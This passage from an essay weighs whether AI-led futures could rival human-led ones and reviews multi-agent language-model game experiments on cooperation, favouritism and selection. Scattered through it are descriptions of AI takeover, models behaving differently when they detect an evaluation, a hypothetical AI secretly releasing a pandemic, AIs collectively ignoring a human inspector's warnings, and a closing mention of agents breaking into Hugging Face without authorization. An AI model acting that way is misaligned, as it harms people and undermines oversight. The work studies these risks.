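Barnett's better point is that doubts about AI consciousness also apply to a future run by humans, because most of the minds in it might be AIs. If there is a 70 percent chance that AIs can be conscious, and nine in ten minds in the human-led future are AIs, the expected value of that future, *H*, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. The expected value of an AI-led future of the same size, *A*, is 0.7, or about 96 percent of *H*. This assumes humans would not take care to build conscious, happy AIs. Barnett expects them to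 build whatever produces goods most cheaply.

Barnett also expects AIs to pick up human ideas about value, because developers train them largely on human writing. They might therefore care about happiness roughly as much as people do. He considers that a low bar, since few people are total utilitarians. Humans bring billions of animals into existence mainly to eat them, and most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to reduce the suffering in them. Barnett thinks unaligned AIs might even be more utilitarian than humans.

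But understanding a value is different from holding it, as Barnett acknowledges. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust well. Human writing also contains much cruelty and greed, and further training to make AIs profitable may matter more than the ideas they first learned from that writing.

Neither reason depends on AIs converging on liberal norms. An AI could be conscious and know what humans value without ever trading with another AI. But the 2024 argument assumes that AIs would keep a civilization running after humans were gone, which would require some cooperation or a single ruler.

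### Does someone have to aim at the good?

Much of the disagreement about *A* concerns where value comes from. Barnett expects much of it to come from agents pursuing their own interests. An AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness to the world as one that makes somebody else happy out of kindness. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib similarly hold that well-governed markets can promote welfare even when the people in them are selfish. If this is right, a large society of satisfied AIs could be very valuable even if none of them cared about making the world good.

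A critic of Barnett's 2024 post replied that nearly all the value would come from those who set out to create it. A computer running lives designed to be good could hold far more value than one running AIs for economic work. People who wanted to create such lives might also be able to buy computing power cheaply, because those who mainly wanted status would bid for scarce things, such as land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, and might sell the rest.

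The ratio of *A* to *H* depends heavily on how much more value deliberate effort creates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose altruists control 10 percent of resources in a human-led future and produce 100 units of value from each unit of resources, while everyone else produces 1. From 100 units of resources, the altruists produce 1,000 units of value and the others 90, for a total of 1,090. An AI-led future with no altruists would produce 100, so *A* would be 9 percent of *H*. If altruistic AIs controlled 1 percent of resources and created lives just as good, *A* would rise to 18 percent. The critic thought those lives might not be as good, because even two groups that both tried to create good experiences might disagree about which were best, and by one group's standards the other might easily get 100 times less value from the same computing power. Overall, the critic guessed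 that AIs that took over might achieve 10 to 30 percent of the possible value.

If deliberate effort is only twice as productive, the human-led future produces 110, and *A* is 91 percent of *H* even if no AI is an altruist. So two people could agree about what AIs would be like and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much more good an altruist can do with the same resources.

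Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, mostly supports the critic. They accept that selfish people can do good without meaning to, as when humanity became vastly richer although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the world. But people had their own reasons to pursue money, because it is useful for almost any purpose. The best possible lives might be so alien that no selfish person would want one, and selfish people might create servants with poor lives. Even where a selfish goal and a good one overlap, pursuing them leads to different amounts of the same thing. Someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more than someone who just likes to be well-read.

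MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for an exception. Perhaps any mind that has a truly good experience can recognize it as good. If so, selfish AIs might all seek the best experiences they could have, and their society could be close to ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" discusses another worry, known as "the tails come apart". Two goals that usually go together may diverge when someone pursues one to an extreme. Good health, for example, helps people both to feel pleasure and to get what they want. But a life designed purely for pleasure might become featureless bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy. AIs with enormous power and values close to human ones might therefore create very little that humans value.

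This argument also weakens the case for human control. If a tiny difference in values can ruin a future, then future humans, whose values will also differ from ours, may ruin it too. Carlsmith writes that such ideas should deepen our discomfort with how much control over the future some AI-risk writers seek.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities for what would happen if humans and AIs reflected on their values for a very long time:

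- Hardly anyone would agree, even among humans.
- Humans would mostly agree with one another, but not with AIs.
- Many humans and many AIs would agree.

Barnett's critic believed something close to the middle possibility, which most favors human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this possibility is less plausible than many people suppose. What humans have in common seems too vague to pick out one ideal future from a vast number of options. If hardly anyone would agree, a human-led future would also be disappointing by most people's standards. If humans and AIs would agree, an AI-led future could be excellent. However, humans do not need to agree completely for *H* to be larger than *A*. From any one person's point of view, other humans only have to agree with that person more than AIs would.

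### Children, companies and future generations

People who think kindly of AI successors often picture them as humanity's children. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano suggested that companies are just as good a comparison. We could imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own strange version of profit, rather than our descendants making strange art among the stars.

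Barnett answers that an automated PepsiCo could still be conscious and enjoy its profits. That is possible, but the real PepsiCo gives little reason to expect it, because it grew without feelings of its own. Whatever satisfaction it produces belongs to the people who work there, own it or drink its products. Without them, a company could presumably keep growing without satisfying anyone.

Christiano left open the possibility that some unaligned AIs would be valuable. He imagined testing a simulated civilization before giving it control. The civilization would pass if, in our position, it would have handed its own future to a decent alien civilization rather than risk extinction. It would also have to check that the aliens were decent, because handing control to a civilization that trusted anyone would be like handing it to a random one. Passing this test requires much more than keeping agreements,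 since the aliens could do nothing in return. The test would be hard to run if the civilization suspected that someone was watching.

Barnett himself compares replacement by AIs to the ordinary succession of human generations. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to people with somewhat different values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so even a utilitarian owes their values to this kind of change. He asks why replacement by AIs should be so much worse if we can accept repeated replacement by other humans.

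A reply in the discussion of his 2024 post used a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, with equal resources behind each. In a human-led future, your values get a thousandth of the resources. If AIs instead hold *S* sets chosen at random from the million, the chance that yours is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, its share is 1/*S*. Your values' expected share is then one millionth, whatever *S* is, so replacement by these AIs would reduce their influence by 99.9 percent on average. Future humans would reduce it much less, because they would have bodies, emotions and upbringings like ours and so would not get their values at random.

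Barnett objects that many kinds of conscious minds might independently come to want to create happy lives, because the idea is simple rather than arbitrary. Different civilizations might all think of building pyramids for the same reason. Critics reply that people probably value happiness because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others. AIs trained on human writing would learn the word "empathy", but it is as uncertain whether they would feel it as whether they would be conscious.

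The value of a human-led future also depends on which humans lead it. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to seize it. Developers try to train AIs to be honest and patient, while evolution often rewarded humans for being cruel. But Forethought also points out that an AI that took over would have shown that its training had failed. Such an AI might be more likely than a human to have values so alien that it created nothing worthwhile. If a project prevented an AI takeover by giving one small group total control, *H* might be far below 1, and the gain over *A* could be small or negative.

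### The people already alive

So far the formula leaves out the people whom a hostile AI would kill. Let *D* be the badness of their deaths, measured on the same scale as *H* and *A*. Lowering the chance of a replacement that kills everyone is then worth

Δ*p*(*H* − *A* + *D*).

Suppose the AI-led future is better than the human one, with *A* at 1.1. If *D* is 0.5, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 − 1.1 + 0.5) = 0.004, compared with −0.001 without *D*. Any value of *D* above 0.1 makes the work worth doing. With *A* at 0.9, the same *D* raises the value from 0.001 to 0.006. Everyone alive would die in an empty world too, so reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.015. When *A* is 0.9, preventing replacement is therefore worth 40 percent as much as preventing an empty world, up from 10 percent without *D*.

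A strict total utilitarian cannot make *D* nearly that large. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain far more than 10²³ human lives, and eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of that. Extinction risk regains its priority only for someone who gives special weight to people already alive, or who thinks killing them is wrong whatever comes afterward. Most people probably believe at least one of these things. One percentage point of extinction risk is also large by ordinary standards, because it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than die worldwide in a typical year.

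In his post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (January 2026), Barnett puts most of the weight on people alive today. He says that human extinction caused by AI would be an absolute disaster, but a "catastrophe of replacement" rather than an astronomical loss. He compares the people AI might kill with the people it might save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in the meantime.

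A billion deaths in ten years is 100 million a year, or 1.25 percent of eight billion people. To be worthwhile, each year of delay would therefore have to lower the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points.

That rate is too high if AI would not save everyone immediately. Barnett wrote in reply to a reader that medical progress depends on a whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, because they also required advances in other industries, such as helium liquefaction. If AI would have saved only a fifth of the people who died during the delay, the required reduction would fall to 0.25 points a year.

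Barnett also argues that the dangers and benefits of AI depend on the same capabilities, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure aging. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI could produce superhuman weapons but not superhuman medicine. But the two outcomes need not be equally likely, because an AI would cure people only if its goals included helping them, and killing people is generally easier than keeping them alive.

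The trade-off depends partly on how much people value extra wealth. In 2024 Barnett cited a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the gains from AI could justify even a one-in-three chance of extinction if the benefit of each extra dollar declines fairly slowly as people get richer. If it declines quickly, even infinite wealth adds little to a comfortable life, and people should accept far less risk. Large risks can become acceptable again if AI also lengthens lives, because people are then weighing the risk of death against the chance of living longer.

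None of this is an argument against safety work that doesn't slow AI down. Barnett opposes delay partly because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not make it much less likely. These are factual claims that don't depend on the value of AI civilizations. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, found problems and fixed them. That method worked because almost everyone survived each accident and could learn from it, which would be impossible after extinction.

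### Losing power peacefully

Cooperation is most important to Barnett's writing on whether AIs would attack people. A peaceful compromise would make extinction less likely, while AI consciousness and shared human ideas would make replacement less bad for the long-run future. A person can accept either claim without the other, because AIs might trade peacefully with people without feeling anything, or kill them despite having rich inner lives.

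In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights. He imagines an AI with roughly human abilities whose only goal is to acquire paper clips. If it can legally own property, it can earn money and buy them. Theft would be a poor strategy, because people might catch the AI and switch it off.

One reader objected that this works only if crime is unprofitable. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance that investigators would catch it and take everything it owned. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so releasing the virus would be profitable. To deter it, the chance of capture would have to be above 50 percent. Barnett thinks that only a small minority of AIs would have goals that are destructive in themselves, but this AI wouldn't need such a goal,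 because it doesn't get sick and would be richer after the pandemic.

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights, and they may live better than before. He borrows Beren Millidge's comparison to landowning aristocrats, who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, though many stayed rich by investing in industry. Barnett doesn't think preventing a similar decline for humanity should automatically be a top priority.

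Barnett also has a moral reason to accept it. Most people would be horrified by parents who genetically engineered a child to be their servant and rewrote its preferences whenever it wanted something else. If an AI had a mind as sophisticated as a person's, Barnett sees no good reason to treat it that way just because it wasn't biological.

In a comment on that post, Lukas Finnveden questioned how AIs would become rich. Aristocrats lost their relative position because other people earned wages, but AIs, like the ems in Hanson's book, would earn little more than their running costs, and humans would start out owning everything. On this account, AIs would not gain much power through hard work alone. People would have to give it to them, or AIs would have to get it in some less peaceful way.

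### A lower priority without trusting AIs

People can rank extinction risk lower without expecting anything good from AIs. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, distinguishes "Surviving", or avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "Flourishing", or the quality of the future if humanity avoids them. He treats a takeover by misaligned AI as having roughly zero value, almost the opposite of Barnett's assumption.

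Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but a future in which it survives is worth only 10 percent of the best one it could achieve. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a 10 percent future, for a gain of 2 percent. Making the surviving future ideal would add 90 percent of the best possible value with a probability of 80 percent, for a gain of 72 percent. That is 36 times as much. In general, if *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is the value of the future given survival, the ratio is

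*S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*].

The bottom three rows of the table use MacAskill's numbers. The top row shows what happens if a good future is easier to reach.

| Chance of surviving (*S*) | Value if humanity survives (*F*) | Potential gain from a better future, compared with removing all risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 80% | 1 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

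The result depends heavily on *F*. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low value with "no easy eutopia", the claim that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A world without poverty or disease might seem wonderful and still waste most of its potential, for example by filling space with digital servants designed never to complain. Someone whose only objection to that world is the servants should choose a higher *F*.

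People disagree about what makes a future excellent. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognizably human with others who hope for a "worthy successor" quite unlike us. The second group might value some AI-led futures highly, and so see a smaller difference in value between humanity surviving and being replaced.

A larger potential gain does not by itself make work on better futures the best choice. If that gain is 36 times the gain from preventing extinction, work on better futures is better only if the same effort achieves more than a thirty-sixth as large a share of its potential gain. MacAskill regards the difficulty of making progress as the strongest objection, since it is far less clear how to improve the distant future than how to prevent a disaster. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are of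 roughly similar priority.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the series, also gives a reason to place less long-run value on preventing an extinction that AI did not cause. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a better-than-even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50 percent chance of settling our part of the cosmos. If both chances were one half, our part of the cosmos would stay empty a quarter of the time. If these civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would then be worth 75 percent less, and the 0.01 in the earlier table would fall to 0.0025.

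MacAskill and Barnett disagree about whether people can shape the far future. Barnett considers it almost impossible to predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and thinks delaying AI might only postpone a future run by AIs. MacAskill replies that today's choices could become permanent. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but leaves the ball in one slot. Values have changed throughout history partly because rulers die and cannot fully control what their successors believe, but AIs need not die, and their makers can design the next generation.

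If MacAskill is right, the values of the first powerful AIs could matter for as long as civilization lasts, so alignment would remain important to a total utilitarian. His proposals for improving the future include preventing dictatorships that rely on AI, giving AIs good values, considering AI rights and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI. Barnett also favors AI rights but wants AI development to speed up.

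## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers can test part of the optimists' prediction by having AI agents play games with one another. The agents are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each one receives the rules in a written prompt and replies with its move. Many of these experiments test whether AIs cooperate, and several test whether cooperation survives competition. Far fewer test whether AIs would adopt liberal rules or extend them to people.

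### Cooperation for different reasons

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, simulated a world in which AIs must earn credits to keep running. Each round costs an AI 10 credits, and any AI whose balance falls below zero is permanently shut down. The AI being tested chooses between packages of paid work for itself and one other AI. In one example, it has 9 credits. It can take a task that pays 1 credit, which leaves it with 0 after the round's cost, so it survives. Or it can choose a package that gives the other AI 100 credits and itself nothing, which leaves it at −1, so it is shut down.

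Perrault and Wilder tested three models and varied how they described the other AI and whether future partners would learn what the model had chosen. GPT Sol 5.6 valued a credit for the other AI as highly as one for itself if the prompt described that AI as its "continuation", as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It valued credits for other AIs less. It became more generous when future partners would learn its choices, which suggests that it cooperated with unfamiliar AIs partly to protect its reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

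Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other AI's credits as highly as its own and would accept its own shutdown to keep another AI running. Its choices were much the same whether or not anyone would find out. Such generosity might survive a shift in power better than cooperation for the sake of reputation.

But small changes in wording had large effects. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to its "continuation" but almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompts were otherwise identical. When the prompt described the game as an evaluation scored on average credits, GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have very stable dispositions, so their choices in this world may not predict what they would do elsewhere.

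### One round of a public-goods game

In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, only one AI makes a choice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, in which every player makes a choice.

At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group that allows rewards and punishments or one that doesn't. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and all members share it equally, whatever they contributed. Members of the first group also get 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 from them.

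If all seven agents join that group and each contributes the full 20 tokens, their pool of 140 grows to 224 and each gets 32. Each also keeps the other 20 tokens, which it didn't spend on rewards or punishments, so it ends the round with 52. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40.

If one agent contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and each agent receives about 27.4. The six contributors end with 47.4 each, and the free rider ends with 67.4 because it also kept its original 20.

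The contributors can make free-riding unprofitable by punishing it. If each spends 1 token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. But each contributor would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others. If only five punish, the free rider ends with 52.4, more than it would have earned by contributing.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through problems before answering, contributed an average of only 5.4 tokens, and 5 or fewer 69 percent of the time. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed an average of 11.1 tokens at its medium setting and always more than 5, so not every reasoning model was a free rider.

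Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards can sustain cooperation among agents inclined to cooperate, but it is less clear that they would deter a determined cheat.

### Habit or calculation?

Results from newer models suggest that reasoning is not the main factor in whether agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. When agents met only once, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

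Different instructions probably explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues told each AI to maximize its own points, which in a one-off game means cheating, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) compared both kinds of prompt in an experiment with six agents. Each agent started with 40 units and chose to contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120, a catastrophe might wipe out everyone's remaining units. When the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the group does best by contributing nothing, which leaves each agent with 36 units on average, compared with 20 if each contributes a fair share of 20. When the risk is 90 percent, contributing nothing leaves an average of only 4 units, while contributing a fair share still leaves 20.

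Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. Four models also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could not help anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, contributed an average of 20.9 units.

Adding a single statement that only the model's own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units, but Grok 4.20 barely changed and still gave away about 37 units. When Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately which strategy was more profitable, three could usually identify it, but this had little effect on how they played.

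These AIs cooperated even when they didn't benefit from it, so their cooperation looks more like a habit than a response to incentives. This only weakly supports Millidge's idea of convergence, because he expects AIs to cooperate for the benefits. A habit might still be useful to people if it were hard to remove, but an owner could largely remove this one from some models with a short instruction.

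Groups can also fail because their models have different habits. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round, and groups of six copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units per round until the last round, when it contributed nothing. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six Gemini agents with a Qwen agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

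### Contracts, reputation and tolerance

Liberal rules include the protection of contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues tested directly in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get 2 points each, and two that cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents can sign a contract that requires a lone cheater to pay the other agent 2 points. If both sign, an agent gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for cheating, whatever the other does.

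Tewolde and colleagues let the agents propose contracts and vote on them. They also tried repeated play, public records of past behavior, and mediators that make moves for any agent willing to delegate. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

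| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| One meeting, no other arrangement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their recent moves | 0.32 | Not tested |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These AIs were told to be selfish, so the results for contracts support Salib and Goldstein's view that the right to make contracts could keep the peace between agents that don't care about each other. However, the experiment enforced every contract automatically. In the real world, a powerful AI might refuse to pay what it owes, and these games can't show who would force it to.

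The results for reputation are less encouraging. The tested AIs cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer that had no record. Fuller records slightly reduced cooperation, perhaps because the models struggled to interpret so much information. Millidge, by contrast, expects AIs' excellent records to help strangers treat one another decently, which large societies depend on.

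Tolerance of agents with different aims is just as important to liberalism, but researchers have hardly tested it. The closest evidence comes from Perrault and Wilder, who told models that another AI spent its spare credits on playing video games. Claude Fable 5.1, which was generous to nearly everyone else, became more willing to let this AI shut down. A liberal society would protect someone with a harmless, unproductive hobby as firmly as anyone else, so this result is slight evidence against the idea that generous AIs will also be tolerant.

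### How a bad convention can spread

AIs can agree on a rule without a leader. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

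Groups of agents running each of the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) settled on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. An agent almost always repeats a letter that has just matched and drops one that has just failed, so a letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches and becomes more common still.

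When the agents had only two letters to choose from, groups settled on one letter more often than the other, even though newly created agents showed no significant preference. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this bias.

Even a bad convention can spread this way, because agents gain from matching each other, whatever they match on. Suppose that instead of choosing between letters, AIs choose whether to pass on or ignore warnings from a human inspector, whose interests don't affect their payoffs. If everyone else ignores the warnings, an AI that passes them on loses 50 points per meeting instead of gaining 100. It gains by switching only if more than half of the others have already switched. Even if agreeing to pass on warnings earned 140 points instead of 100, at least 44 percent of the others would have to switch first.

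People get stuck in the same way. Many gentlemen who disliked dueling still accepted challenges, because refusing would have cost them their reputation.

A committed minority can overturn a convention, whether good or bad. After a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. With Llama-3-70B, the weaker of two conventions collapsed when these agents made up 2 percent of the group, or one agent in 48. With Llama-2-70B, the share needed was as high as 67 percent. If real norms among AIs were as fragile as the weakest of these conventions, a single hacker might be able to replace a good norm.

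### Outsiders and weaker agents

The most relevant evidence on whether AIs would include humans is how they treat AIs outside their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents separate choices in which they could also keep points for themselves.

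Group names alone had a modest effect, and agents typically gave about 2 more points to their own side. The behavior they had seen from others mattered more. In eleven of the OpenAI models, ten rounds of history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism, which also extended to strangers with the same group name.

Chen next replaced the real history with invented ones, and the agents copied whatever behavior they read about. If they read that everyone had treated both groups equally, favoritism nearly disappeared. If they read that their own group had favored the other group, they favored it too.

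AIs that started out treating humans fairly might continue to do so, and newcomers might learn from them. But if the first powerful AIs treated humans as outsiders, later ones might copy that too.

The newest models were more even-handed. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism. But GPT-6 Astra became much less even-handed when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group had favored its own members.

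Many models also judged individuals on their own records. When choosing between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, eleven OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored the member of their own group. When one member of a group behaved badly, the agents gave that member less but did not punish the rest of the group. Judging people as individuals is an important liberal principle, and a person who dealt fairly with AIs would benefit if AIs applied it to humans.

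All of Chen's outsiders were AIs with the same abilities and the same ten points as everyone else, whereas humans might be much slower than the AIs around them and have little to offer. Perrault and Wilder came closer to testing how AIs treat weaker members by giving some AIs too few credits to survive without help, but those at risk were still AIs. GPT Sol 5.6 sometimes let another AI shut down in return for 100 extra credits, though usually less than half the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 generally refused.

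None of these experiments had a human player. Some compared AIs with people who had played among themselves in earlier studies. A direct test would put one or two humans among many AIs, give the humans less to contribute and no way to retaliate, and see whether the AIs still left them a fair share. Until researchers run such tests, cooperation between AIs is poor evidence that people would be safe. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, called it a crucial open question how to create agents that learn to cooperate for society's benefit but refuse to collude against humans.

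### What happens when the successful multiply

Hendrycks fears that even if most AIs cooperate today, selfish ones will earn more and spread. Several experiments simulate this process by letting successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, selection often favors cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated an earlier study with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds, with the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0). Strategies with higher payoffs then spread through a simulated population of twelve until one type had taken over.

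When all three types started out equally common, aggressive strategies would have won 33 percent of the time by chance, but they won only 2 to 27 percent of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Mistakes removed much of cooperation's advantage. When one move in ten came out wrong, aggressive strategies won 14 to 40 percent of the time, probably because accidental betrayals set off retaliation.

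Aggressive strategies did best when they started with eight of the twelve places and agents made mistakes, winning between 52 and 77 percent of the time. Starting with that many places, they would have won 67 percent of the time by chance, and for most of the models and prompts they did slightly worse than that.

Large anonymous groups had much worse results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for either a selfish agent or one that cared about the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. The table shows the population's total payoff after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible).

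| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Using a shared resource | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, at least 81 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. In the public-goods game, this is partly because an agent gets back only about 3 percent of each token it contributes in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of four. Cooperators in small groups are also more likely to end up together and earn more than everyone else.

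The agents in this study couldn't talk to each other, and they knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. A coalition of the kind Millidge describes could hardly form under those conditions, because its members couldn't identify cheats. The results are therefore a good reason to worry about large anonymous markets, but they provide little evidence about societies with courts and reputations.

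The shared-resource game resembles GovSim, an earlier simulation in which Piatti and colleagues tested AIs in 2024. The AIs had to avoid taking too much from a common supply. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions.

A larger population can help cooperation if the groups within it stay small. When Huynh and colleagues applied selection to a single group of six, it favored the model that contributed least. At 90 percent risk, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30 playing in groups of six, selection favored the fair-share player at moderate and high risk. A free rider always does better than the others in its group, even if it ruins them all, but in a larger population it also has to compete with members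 of groups it hasn't ruined.

The outcome can also depend on the model. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had agents decide how much to give to others who could not repay them directly. The more successful half of each generation survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those based on GPT-4o stopped cooperating. A model's developer is a poor guide to how cooperative it will be, since another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's study.

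Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether generosity grew because generous agents did better or because Claude tended to rewrite its advice in a more generous way. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a comparison group that changed without selection, though its experiment was about arithmetic rather than cooperation. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions answered a question in each of 25 rounds, and altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced any that went bankrupt.

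In one version of this market, an agent earned 100 credits for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 credit for each token, or fragment of text, that it wrote. At first the average agent wrote about 309 tokens a round, so it lost about 209 credits each time and would have used up its initial 1,000 in five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but they showed less of their working, and the share of correct answers fell from 37 to 10 percent. In the group without selection, the share rose from 38 to 67 percent, although that rise could have been due to chance.

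No agent knew how the market paid, so none was trying to cheat. The market reduced accuracy only because accuracy took more words. Fairness to people could disappear in the same way if it made AIs slower or more expensive, even if no customer wanted unfair AIs.

### What the games leave out

These experiments can't show that AIs with very different values would converge on the same norms. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, which includes a lot of advice about sharing, fairness and even the prisoner's dilemma. When they split something equally, they may be imitating people rather than discovering that fairness benefits them. Most of the experiments also use copies of a single model in each group, and even rival companies train their models on much of the same text. An AI that developed its values another way might behave quite differently.

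The models tested may not be representative. Huynh et al. and Willis et al. mostly used smaller, cheaper models. Companies may well choose such models when they need thousands of agents, but Chen's results show that the most advanced models can behave differently.

The stakes are also low, because an AI gains nothing lasting from points in a game. Even small stakes made a large difference in Chen's study. A group name alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism on many models when agents divided points they could not keep, but the effect usually fell to about 2 when they could keep them.

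Some models also recognize that they are in a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned the possibility in 19 percent of the replies that Perrault and Wilder checked from their basic setting. Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, GLM 5.3 mentioned this only 46 percent of the time, so a model can have this information without mentioning it. An AI that behaves well because it thinks researchers are watching may behave differently when they are not.

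Above all, no agent in these games can seize lasting power. An agent that cheats can win a round or bankrupt a rival, but it can't rewrite the rules, take over the computer that runs the game or permanently stop the others from challenging it. In the public-goods game, a free rider that ends one round with 67 tokens begins the next with the same allowance as everyone else. Both Millidge's hopes and the pessimists' fears depend on what AIs would do if one of them could keep its winnings and use them to gain control.

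## Observations of AI agents and developers in the world

AI agents have interacted in ways nobody planned. The most detailed record of this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack.

### The Hugging Face attack

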